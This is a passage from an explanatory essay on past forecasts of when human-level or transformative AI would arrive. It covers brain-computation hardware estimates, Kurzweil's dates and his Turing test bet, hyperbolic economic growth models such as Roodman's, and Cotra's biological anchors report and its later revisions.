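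The other approach is to count connections. Bostrom multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10<sup>17</sup>. He treated this as close to an upper limit because the calculation assumes that every neuron does separate, useful work. In a 2005 postscript, he estimated that simulating a whole brain in the detail planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to model brain tissue, would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

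Muehlhauser gave these forecasts very little weight, partly because the estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. That seems too harsh a criticism of the hardware dates, since even the 200,000-fold difference between the retina and Blue Brain estimates shifts the date by only 26 years if computer power doubles every 18 months.

### Moravec's changing dates

As a student in the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions, and he found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) traced how his expectations changed from then on. The table combines his account with what he published at the time and a later estimate that Muehlhauser reports.

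| When | Brain estimate | Computer he had in mind | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | A supercomputer, if AI got as much effort as weapons research | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | A $10 million supercomputer, then a $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010, then by 2030 |
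| 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |
| 2009 | Not stated | A $1,000 computer | 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec's memory was not perfect. The 1988 dates come from his book *Mind Children*, but in 2004 he misremembered the book's price for a personal computer as $10,000. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

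Moravec's date slipped by more than 40 years between 1974 and 1998, and most of the delay came from assuming a much cheaper computer. Raising his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold adds about 10 years if computer power doubles every 18 months. Lowering the price of the machine from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds more than 30. Moravec no longer expected anyone to pay for an AI project on the scale of the Apollo programme. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. This was a serious misjudgement, since AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computers, and it made his dates later than they needed to be.

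His date has been fairly stable since 1988. In the 1990s he raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold, which by itself would have made the date later. But newer data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had thought, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Moravec expected the machines to need more than hardware, but the time he allowed for the rest varied. In 1988, *Mind Children* predicted human equivalence in 40 years, by 2028. A decade later he expected cheap computers to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, but *Rise of the Robots* gave 2050 as the date when they would start to rival human intelligence. Neither 2028 nor 2050 has arrived, so both predictions are still open.

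### Waltz, Vinge and Bostrom

David Waltz published his forecast in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He started from the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors, and used a colleague's estimate that the brain was about twenty million times faster. Five Connection Machines would cost $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the time, and together would still be four million times slower than the brain. The US military was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power in ten years, or about one doubling a year. Waltz calculated that at that rate, $20 million would buy a computer as fast as the brain by 2012.

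He estimated the cost of memory separately. In 1988, as much memory as he thought the brain had would have cost about $20 trillion. The price had been falling tenfold every five years, so in thirty years it would fall to $20 million. He therefore gave 2017 as the date for a computer with the potential to match human intelligence.

Waltz was too optimistic about speed. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Titan, cost about $100 million and was still well short of his estimate for the brain. But he thought the hardware might be "the easiest part" of building an intelligent machine, and that working out the structure of the mind and engineering the software would probably take until well beyond 2017. Even then, he added, a machine might need twenty years of education, as people do. "Well beyond 2017" is too vague to be proved wrong, but it was a better guide than a precise date for the hardware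 alone would have been.

In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted intelligence greater than any human's, a higher target than human-level AI. He expected it within thirty years, based on the steady progress of hardware. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years already, so Vinge added a more specific range, writing that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". It did not occur before 2005. The later date has not yet passed, and Vinge did not present it as a firm deadline.

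Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach his lower estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and his upper one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that powerful. He relied on neuroscience for the software, and suggested that researchers might understand the basic principles of the brain well enough to copy them by about 2012, an estimate he called "a wild guess".

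His paper, according to its abstract, outlines the case for superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century, but it would be unfair to score him as having predicted it by 2033. In a 2008 postscript he explained that there was also a case against, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

### Kurzweil's two dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise this kind of forecast. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted human-level AI by 2029, with a machine passing a demanding version of the Turing test. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted the singularity in 2045. People often confuse the two dates, both of which he kept in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

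In 1999, Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by about 2020, which left nine years for the software to catch up before his date of 2029.

Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on far more computing power than a single brain's. He reckoned that by then $1,000 would buy 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second, and that the machine intelligence produced in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *The Singularity Is Near* puts the brain at about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, which $1,000 was to buy in 2020. Going from there to 10<sup>26</sup> in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. With a doubling time of 18 months,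 the date would be about 2070.

The faster pace comes from what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), a pair of essays for a public wager. Transistors on chips were the fifth technology to carry the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one technology neared its limits, researchers worked harder on the next. Kurzweil argued that the growth rate was also increasing exponentially. The succession of technologies is a reasonable reading of history, but the 2045 date also depends on the growth rate continuing to increase exponentially for decades.

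Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book. The predictions were "surprisingly good", but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate, which made the researchers more doubtful about his later predictions. In 2020, Armstrong organised another round for the book's predictions about 2019, and most of the verdicts were "false". Kurzweil's record got worse as he looked further ahead. Many of the graded predictions were about everyday technology, so the results are only indirect evidence about human-level AI.

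### When the hardware arrived

The forecasts for expensive computers did well, and those for cheap ones had mixed results.

| Brain estimate | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | By 2004 a university had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers and passed it for about $6 million |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | A supercomputer between 2004 and 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005 |
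| 10<sup>14</sup> | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s | Nearly: in 2022 Nvidia released a $1,599 graphics card that could do about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | A $1,000 computer by about 2020 | Missed: hardware at that price was hundreds of times too slow, though supercomputers had passed it by 2013 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | A supercomputer between 2015 and 2024 | The American supercomputer Summit passed it in 2018 |

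According to Muehlhauser, by 2015 anyone could pay about $3 an hour to rent as much computing power as Moravec estimated the brain has.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a test that helps explain why the hardware forecasts held up. The test is whether the trend would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. They found it hard to think of a small change that would have broken Moore's law, provided that technological civilisation survived and perhaps that there was a free market.

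Human-level AI did not appear as soon as supercomputers reached the estimated computing power. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, Bostrom noted in a postscript that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and he found no major one in 2008 either. By 2018, when Summit passed Bostrom's upper estimate, machines could recognise images and beat the best Go players, but no program could hold a sensible conversation for long. If Chen and colleagues are right that general intelligence existed by February 2026, it came about 20 years after supercomputers reached the lower estimate and eight years after they reached the upper one. If the target is HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, it has not yet been reached.

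### Hardware is not software

The obvious objection is that a fast computer is no use without the right program. In 2016 most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought software would be the main obstacle. As an example, he said computers had probably matched the power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that survived outdoors, found its own energy and worked with others to build a home. Some forecasters added years for the difficulty of software, but as far as he could tell they had all chosen the number by intuition.

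Moravec argued that AI had failed for lack of hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second, because researchers moved from multimillion-dollar computers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the mid-1980s. After 1990 the power available to researchers doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars long distances. Progress had been steady all along in chess, the one well-known area where companies had kept lending researchers their best machines.

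This is good evidence that weak computers held the field back, but much weaker evidence that faster computers would be enough to produce human-level AI. Chess suits fast machines unusually well because a program can play better by searching more moves ahead. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for writing a novel or running a business.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, put the case against Kurzweil most fully in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. As AI Impacts summarises it, the article argues that superhuman AI will not bring about a singularity by 2045. Allen's main reason was what he called the "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Faster computers wouldn't remove this difficulty,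 and Allen thought human-level software would need a deep understanding of how people think.

Kurzweil replied that the brain's design is simpler than it looks, an argument he had already made in *Bet 1*. He estimated that the human genome, with repetition removed, holds only about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. A description of all the brain's connections would be about a million times longer. He argued that the genome therefore can't list the connections and must instead contain rules for growing a brain that then organises itself through experience. Researchers would have to find those rules, and could leave the rest to learning.

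Bostrom had gathered biological evidence for a similar view. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Much of the cortex therefore seems to be general-purpose learning machinery.

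Kurzweil's reply shows that the initial design could be compact, but not that anyone would find it soon, because a short program can be extremely hard to work out from what it does. Given the evidence in 2011, Allen was right that nobody could predict when the design would be found.

### What deep learning changed

In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics processors won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of its methods were decades old, and the main change was in the amount of computation and data. Since then, developers have repeatedly improved AI systems by training larger networks with more computation. This is roughly what Moravec would have expected.

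It also weakens Allen's argument. He may well have been right that understanding the mind gets harder and harder, but engineers built language models without understanding the brain first. They train these models with backpropagation, which adjusts the strength of each connection in a network to reduce the network's errors. Bostrom had dismissed backpropagation in 1998 as biologically unrealistic and hard to scale beyond a few thousand artificial neurons, and expected neuroscience to supply something better.

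Critics can point out that the early hardware dates still failed as predictions of AI. The field also needed huge collections of text and new network designs, including the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and is used by most language models. Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, he will have been largely wrong about how researchers would get there. He expected them to reverse-engineer the brain region by region, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries by the 2020s.

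Deep learning makes it harder to separate the contributions of hardware and software. Muehlhauser noted that people often credit its success to certain algorithms happening to suit graphics processors, and asked how much was due to each. He thought the larger flaw in these forecasts was that they measured operations per second and left out improvements in algorithms, which may matter just as much and which nobody had a clear way to extrapolate.

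Another problem is that all these forecasts used a working brain as their anchor. An AI developer must train a network before anyone can use it, and training takes vastly more computation than answering a question. Moravec partly recognized this in 1998, when he predicted that large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in robots, would process big training sets and that manufacturers would copy the results into cheaper machines. But his date did not account for this extra computation. The best-known forecast of 2020 used the total computation needed for training as its anchor.

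Muehlhauser found it "a bit interesting" that hardware extrapolations agreed so closely with the dates experts gave in surveys. But he cautioned that Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts had been widely known for years and might have strongly influenced the experts. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence for a mid-century date than it appears.

### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil (2002) explains in *A wager on the Turing test* that they meant it to be the first long-term wager run by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. The $20,000 at stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

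Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from having a body, feelings and experience of the world, and that people never write much of it down. He therefore thought a smart judge would detect a machine that had learned by reading, and that scanning a library might at best produce a kind of idiot savant. Kurzweil expected a machine with basic language skills to extend its knowledge quickly by reading books and millions of websites. Language models have since learned to converse about feelings and physical experience mainly from text, which was very unlikely if Kapor's argument was right. Kurzweil was much closer to the truth on this point, although a determined judge can still identify the models as machines.

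The bet's rules are far stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each interview the machine and three humans for two hours each. To pass, the machine must fool at least two of the judges and be ranked at least as human as two of the people. The March 2025 result that Chen and colleagues cite came from five-minute conversations, so it doesn't settle the bet.

Kurzweil has not accepted weak evidence in favour of his forecast. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil tried the program himself, found it lacking and published the transcript. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

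The bet is still open in late 2026. Matthew_Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a machine would pass under the bet's rules before 2030. By October 2025 the question had attracted 525 forecasters, who together gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

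## Can a date be read off the long-run growth of population and the economy?

Kurzweil's date of 2045 assumes that the growth of computing keeps speeding up. Other forecasters have looked for the same pattern in much older records of population and economic output. Both grew very slowly for thousands of years and then very fast, and several of the curves that fit this history go to infinity in the first half of the 21st century.

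### How growth can reach infinity

In exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. It can become enormous, but it is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger. The usual equation is

dy/dt = a·y<sup>1+b</sup>

where y is the size of the population or economy, dy/dt is how fast it is increasing, and a and b are constants that the forecaster fits to the data. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, a·y<sup>b</sup>. If b is 0, the growth rate is always a, and growth is exponential. If b is above 0, the solution is

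y = [a·b·(T − t)]<sup>−1/b</sup>

where t is the year and T is a date that depends on the starting size. As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and y goes to infinity.

Doubling times make the reason easier to see. When b is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the next 25, and the total never exceeds 200 years however many doublings there are. When b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the total is about 341 years. The total is finite for any b above 0.

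### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois applied this equation to world population in the journal *Science*. Crowding slows the growth of most species because individuals compete for food. People communicate and cooperate, so the three researchers suggested that a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

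population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)<sup>0.99</sup>

The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the researchers chose Friday the 13th. Their margin of error was 5.5 years, far too wide to pick out a day, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks the choice shows that they were joking. The table compares their formula with population figures from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a technical paper that accompanies his essay.

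| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2019 | 23 billion | 7.6 billion |

The formula did well for about thirty years. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

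By then the trend had broken. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, whereas the formula implied a rise from 1.7 per cent in 1968 to almost 13 per cent in 2019. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. One explanation Roodman cites is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Von Foerster's team had recommended smaller families, of just over two children, to avoid the doomsday.

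The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The forecast was wrong, although the researchers had said only what would happen if the old pattern continued. It was not about AI, but it matters here because later writers used the same mathematics, and because a curve that had fitted two thousand years of data failed within a few decades. The data also did not settle the date firmly. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, notes that a doomsday of about 2100 with a higher exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

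### Solomonoff and Hanson

Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who attended the Dartmouth workshop, applied the idea of feedback to research. If machines can do the work of computer scientists, they can help improve machines, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) got his dates by estimating how long each step would take, rather than by fitting a curve to history. He allowed 1 to 50 years for a general theory of problem solving, which gives 1986 to 2035. Self-improving machines and machines that understand English would take another 5 to 10 years, which gives 1991 to 2045. Later steps lead to AGI between about 2022 and 2076.

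That range is 54 years wide, and 49 of those years come from the guess about the general theory. Solomonoff expected the hardware for one of the later machines to cost only about $100,000 by 2005, so he evidently thought the ideas would be harder to get than the computers. It is too early to tell whether his prediction is right.

The economist Robin Hanson also described growth as accelerating, but in a series of steps rather than along a single curve. Hanson (2000) used estimates of world output going back to the Stone Age, which the economic historian Brad De Long had worked out largely from population figures. He modelled output as the sum of several exponentials, each with its own fixed doubling time. The slowest starts out largest and accounts for most of the total for a long time, until a faster one that began very small overtakes it. In this model, farming and industry each began a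 new "mode" of growth.

Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* gives Hanson's doubling times as roughly 900 years after the arrival of farming and 15 years since the Second World War. That is about a sixtyfold speed-up, and another of the same size would make the economy double every three months. According to Roodman, Hanson's own extrapolation gave a doubling time of days or weeks for the next growth mode, and Hanson expected very large changes within a century.

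Two years earlier, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had reached a later date by a different method. It described a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast one, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Hanson thought the switch from slow to fast might come around 2150. Neither paper calculates when anyone would build a thinking machine. AI is one candidate for the technology that starts the next mode, and the timing is extrapolated from a handful of earlier transitions, which is very little evidence.

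### Roodman's date of 2047

David Roodman of Open Philanthropy made the most rigorous attempt. His preferred series of world output, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people producing $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

Roodman argues that hyperbolic growth follows naturally from standard economics. Richer societies spend more on research, and an idea, unlike a tractor, can be used by everyone at once. The usual textbook model instead assumes that technology improves at a fixed pace, however rich a society becomes, so its growth settles at a steady rate.

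In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units in the next generation, from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation.

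Roodman's model also adds a random shock to growth at every moment, and a plague or an early invention affects everything afterwards. In his simulations of alternative histories from 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. The best fit put b at 0.55. Starting from the actual output of 2019, the model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. It put the chance that output would never explode at about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, but that figure holds only if the model has the right structure.

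The date depends on which data go in:

| Data | Median date |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (Roodman's preference) | 2047 |
| The same, but from 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| The preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 2031 |
| Population instead of output | 2175 |

The 2031 result is the most informative because 19 more years of data brought the predicted explosion only three years closer, from 31 years away in 2000 to 28 years away in 2019.

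Recent growth has been much too slow for the curve. In a smooth version of the model, the growth rate is 1 ÷ (b × years remaining), so an economy heading for infinity in 2047 should have grown by about 6.5 per cent in 2019. The world economy grew by 2.9 per cent that year. By 2026 the required rate is nearly 9 per cent, about three times the world economy's usual pace. Roodman himself reports that his model predicted faster growth than occurred in recent decades, and that it did not predict the industrial revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated histories.

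Roodman's equation does not include AI, which he brings in afterwards as the most plausible cause of such an explosion. 2047 is also the date of infinite output, and human-level AI would presumably have to come earlier. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, his colleague Tom Davidson works out a more useful figure, a 50 per cent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. That is about ten times its usual rate, so AI that caused it would count as transformative.

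### How good are the early figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the 20th century. The best-known case for it is a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who used population figures going back a million years. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The atlas that Kremer and Roodman both relied on contains a joke that its numbers weren't pulled out of the sky, "Well, not often."

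Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well as a curve that had been steepening for millennia. When he started in 10,000 BCE and added one data point at a time, b was not significantly above zero until about 1750. Using newer data, Yakovenko found something similar in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*. Population first grew exponentially, then gradually faster than exponentially, and only around 1700 did it begin to follow a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity in 2030.

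Archaeology gives another reason for doubt. Researchers can estimate past population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in each period. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015) used this method in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* and found that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than foraging societies in North America at the time. This also casts doubt on Hanson's account, in which farming started one of the growth modes.

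Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the accelerating curve in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were mostly noise, because a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for 1 CE could change the result. But he argued that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with one constant growth rate per era fits that period badly. Such a model also needs more adjustable numbers, which makes it easier to fit to any history. He distrusted the radiocarbon evidence because people leave different remains when their way of life changes.

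Roodman mostly sided with Christiano. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he pointed out that Garfinkel had often tested whether b equals 1, even though any b above 0 is enough for the growth curve to reach infinity. Garfinkel accepted the point. Roodman conceded that growth may have sped up in bursts, and that these may all be over.

More accurate ancient figures might not change Roodman's date much. When he scaled the early estimates up or down by as much as a factor of 2.7, the median stayed between 2043 and 2050. Garfinkel's objection that the industrial revolution may have been a one-off is more damaging, because it challenges the choice of curve. If it was a one-off, there is no reason to expect another acceleration in 2047 or any other year.

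### Could AI restart the acceleration?

Output cannot become infinite, because inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives limited energy from the sun. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that his model stops working at some point, and that the world economy may be less stable than economists usually assume. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the same feedback made output take off and then crash to almost nothing.

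In *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander showed that the economy's doubling time fell along a nearly straight line until around 1960. Had the trend continued, the doubling time would have reached zero in the early 21st century. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) describes the loop behind the old trend, in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The acceleration stopped because falling birth rates broke the link between output and people.

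If AI can do research, a richer world could build more researchers even when its people have few children, and growth could accelerate. Davidson argues that this is consistent with the steady growth of the past century. In the growth models he finds most plausible, ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs a growing number of researchers. The same models produce accelerating growth once extra output can be used to add researchers.

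This is a good reason not to dismiss explosive growth just because von Foerster's date failed, but accepting it means giving up the claim that history supplies the date. The old loop has been broken for about sixty years. If AI restores it, growth will take off some time after machines can do research, and a forecaster has to study AI to say when that will be.

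## How did the 2020 estimate from training computation reach 2050, and how has it fared?

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single AI model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Earlier forecasters such as Moravec had estimated when computers would match a working brain. Cotra gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, and her median date was about 2050.

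Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was well over 150 pages long. When she released it, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux". Readers tended to remember the date without this warning.

### Six guesses at the computation needed

Nobody knew how much computation training such a model would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra reasoned that the brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing a brain might indicate how much a machine would need. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report, explains the six ways she estimated that computation.

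For the *lifetime* anchor, Cotra estimated that a human brain performs roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP between birth and age 32. She raised this to 10<sup>28</sup>, partly because human technology is usually less efficient than nature. The lower figure would also have implied a good chance that a training run as large as the one for AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, could produce transformative AI.

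For the *evolution* anchor, she estimated the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed about 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, and got 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Some readers treated this as an upper limit, but *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that a developer who copied evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment, which could take far more computing resources than storing text or running an Atari game.

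The three *neural network* anchors start from a model that does as much computation per second of experience as a brain. The more parameters (adjustable connection strengths) a network of that size has, the more training examples it needs. Each example takes up an amount of experience that Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must run before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback in about a second, but one that learns to manage research projects might not get any for months.

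training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

A horizon a thousand times longer therefore multiplies the training computation required by a thousand. Cotra's short horizons ran from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones from 17 minutes to 12 days, and her long ones from 12 days to 32 years. She considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

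The *genome* anchor also uses the brain's computing speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each training example lasts years, because in evolution it took about that long for a genetic change to prove helpful or not.

### From a requirement to a year

Cotra then projected three trends. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025, with that amount doubling every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, with spending doubling every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output, a limit she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

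The table gives Cotra's median requirements and her assumptions about algorithms, as quoted by a reader replying to Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The weights come from Epoch AI. The last column is a simplified calculation. It assumes that each trend runs at full speed until it reaches its limit, and that US output starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3 per cent a year.

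| Anchor | FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Better algorithms halve it every | Largest possible saving | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 35% together with long horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
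| Long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 35% together with short horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2078 |

The last 10 per cent of the weight covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the model needs 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods, and the largest budget in 2025, $1 billion, buys 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Better algorithms reduce the requirement to 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> by 2040, after which they bring no further savings. Over the same fifteen years, the computation a dollar buys grows 64-fold and the largest budget grows about 180-fold, so a developer can afford about 4.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in 2040, still six or seven times too little. Spending reaches its limit of about $400 billion in 2042 and then grows only as fast as the economy. The developer can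 afford the model in about 2044.

Changing one input at a time moves that date by very different amounts:

| Change | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement ten times lower | 2040 | 4 years earlier |
| Requirement ten times higher | 2051 | 7 years later |
| Largest budget in 2025 is $100 million | 2047 | 3 years later |
| Spending doubles every year | 2044 | None |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 2056 | 12 years later |
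| Hardware prices halve every 4.1 years | 2054 | 10 years later |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with the same limit | 2044 | None |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with no limit | 2032 | 12 years earlier |

Faster growth in spending makes no difference on this path because developers reach the 1 per cent limit sooner and then have to wait for cheaper hardware. Faster algorithmic progress makes no difference either unless the thousandfold limit is also removed. The limits therefore matter as much as the growth rates.

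### Why such a wide range still gives a date near 2050

The evolution anchor is ten trillion times the lifetime anchor, but Cotra could still get a date from them, partly because of exponential growth, as with the hardware forecasts. While all three trends on the medium-horizon path continue at their full rates, they combine to a factor of about 2.6 a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two and a half years. Later, the limits make each factor of ten take longer, as the second table shows.

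The other reason is that a median doesn't depend on how far out the extreme values are. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have roughly a third of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor takes the total past half, so the median falls within the medium-horizon anchor's range. If the evolution anchor were a thousand times higher, the last part of the distribution would move further past 2100, but the median would hardly change.

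Cotra's full model uses a broad range for each anchor instead of a single figure. It put the probability of transformative AI at about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chances in the near term, when regulation or some other unforeseen bottleneck might slow progress. She thought it understated the chances for later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

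Pooling the anchors was controversial. Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach. Cotra chose the weights by judgement, and no measurement could have shown that the medium horizon deserved 30 per cent and evolution 10.

The model's inputs were also open to disagreement. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's model and anchors but replaced the trends with the median answers of about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions. They had taken part in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their answers moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the difference came from spending, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years, and to a lesser extent from hardware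 prices, which they expected to halve every 4.1 years. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI less than a 4 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, while the model with their inputs gave 35 per cent.

### The move to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median forward to about 2040. She now gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2036.

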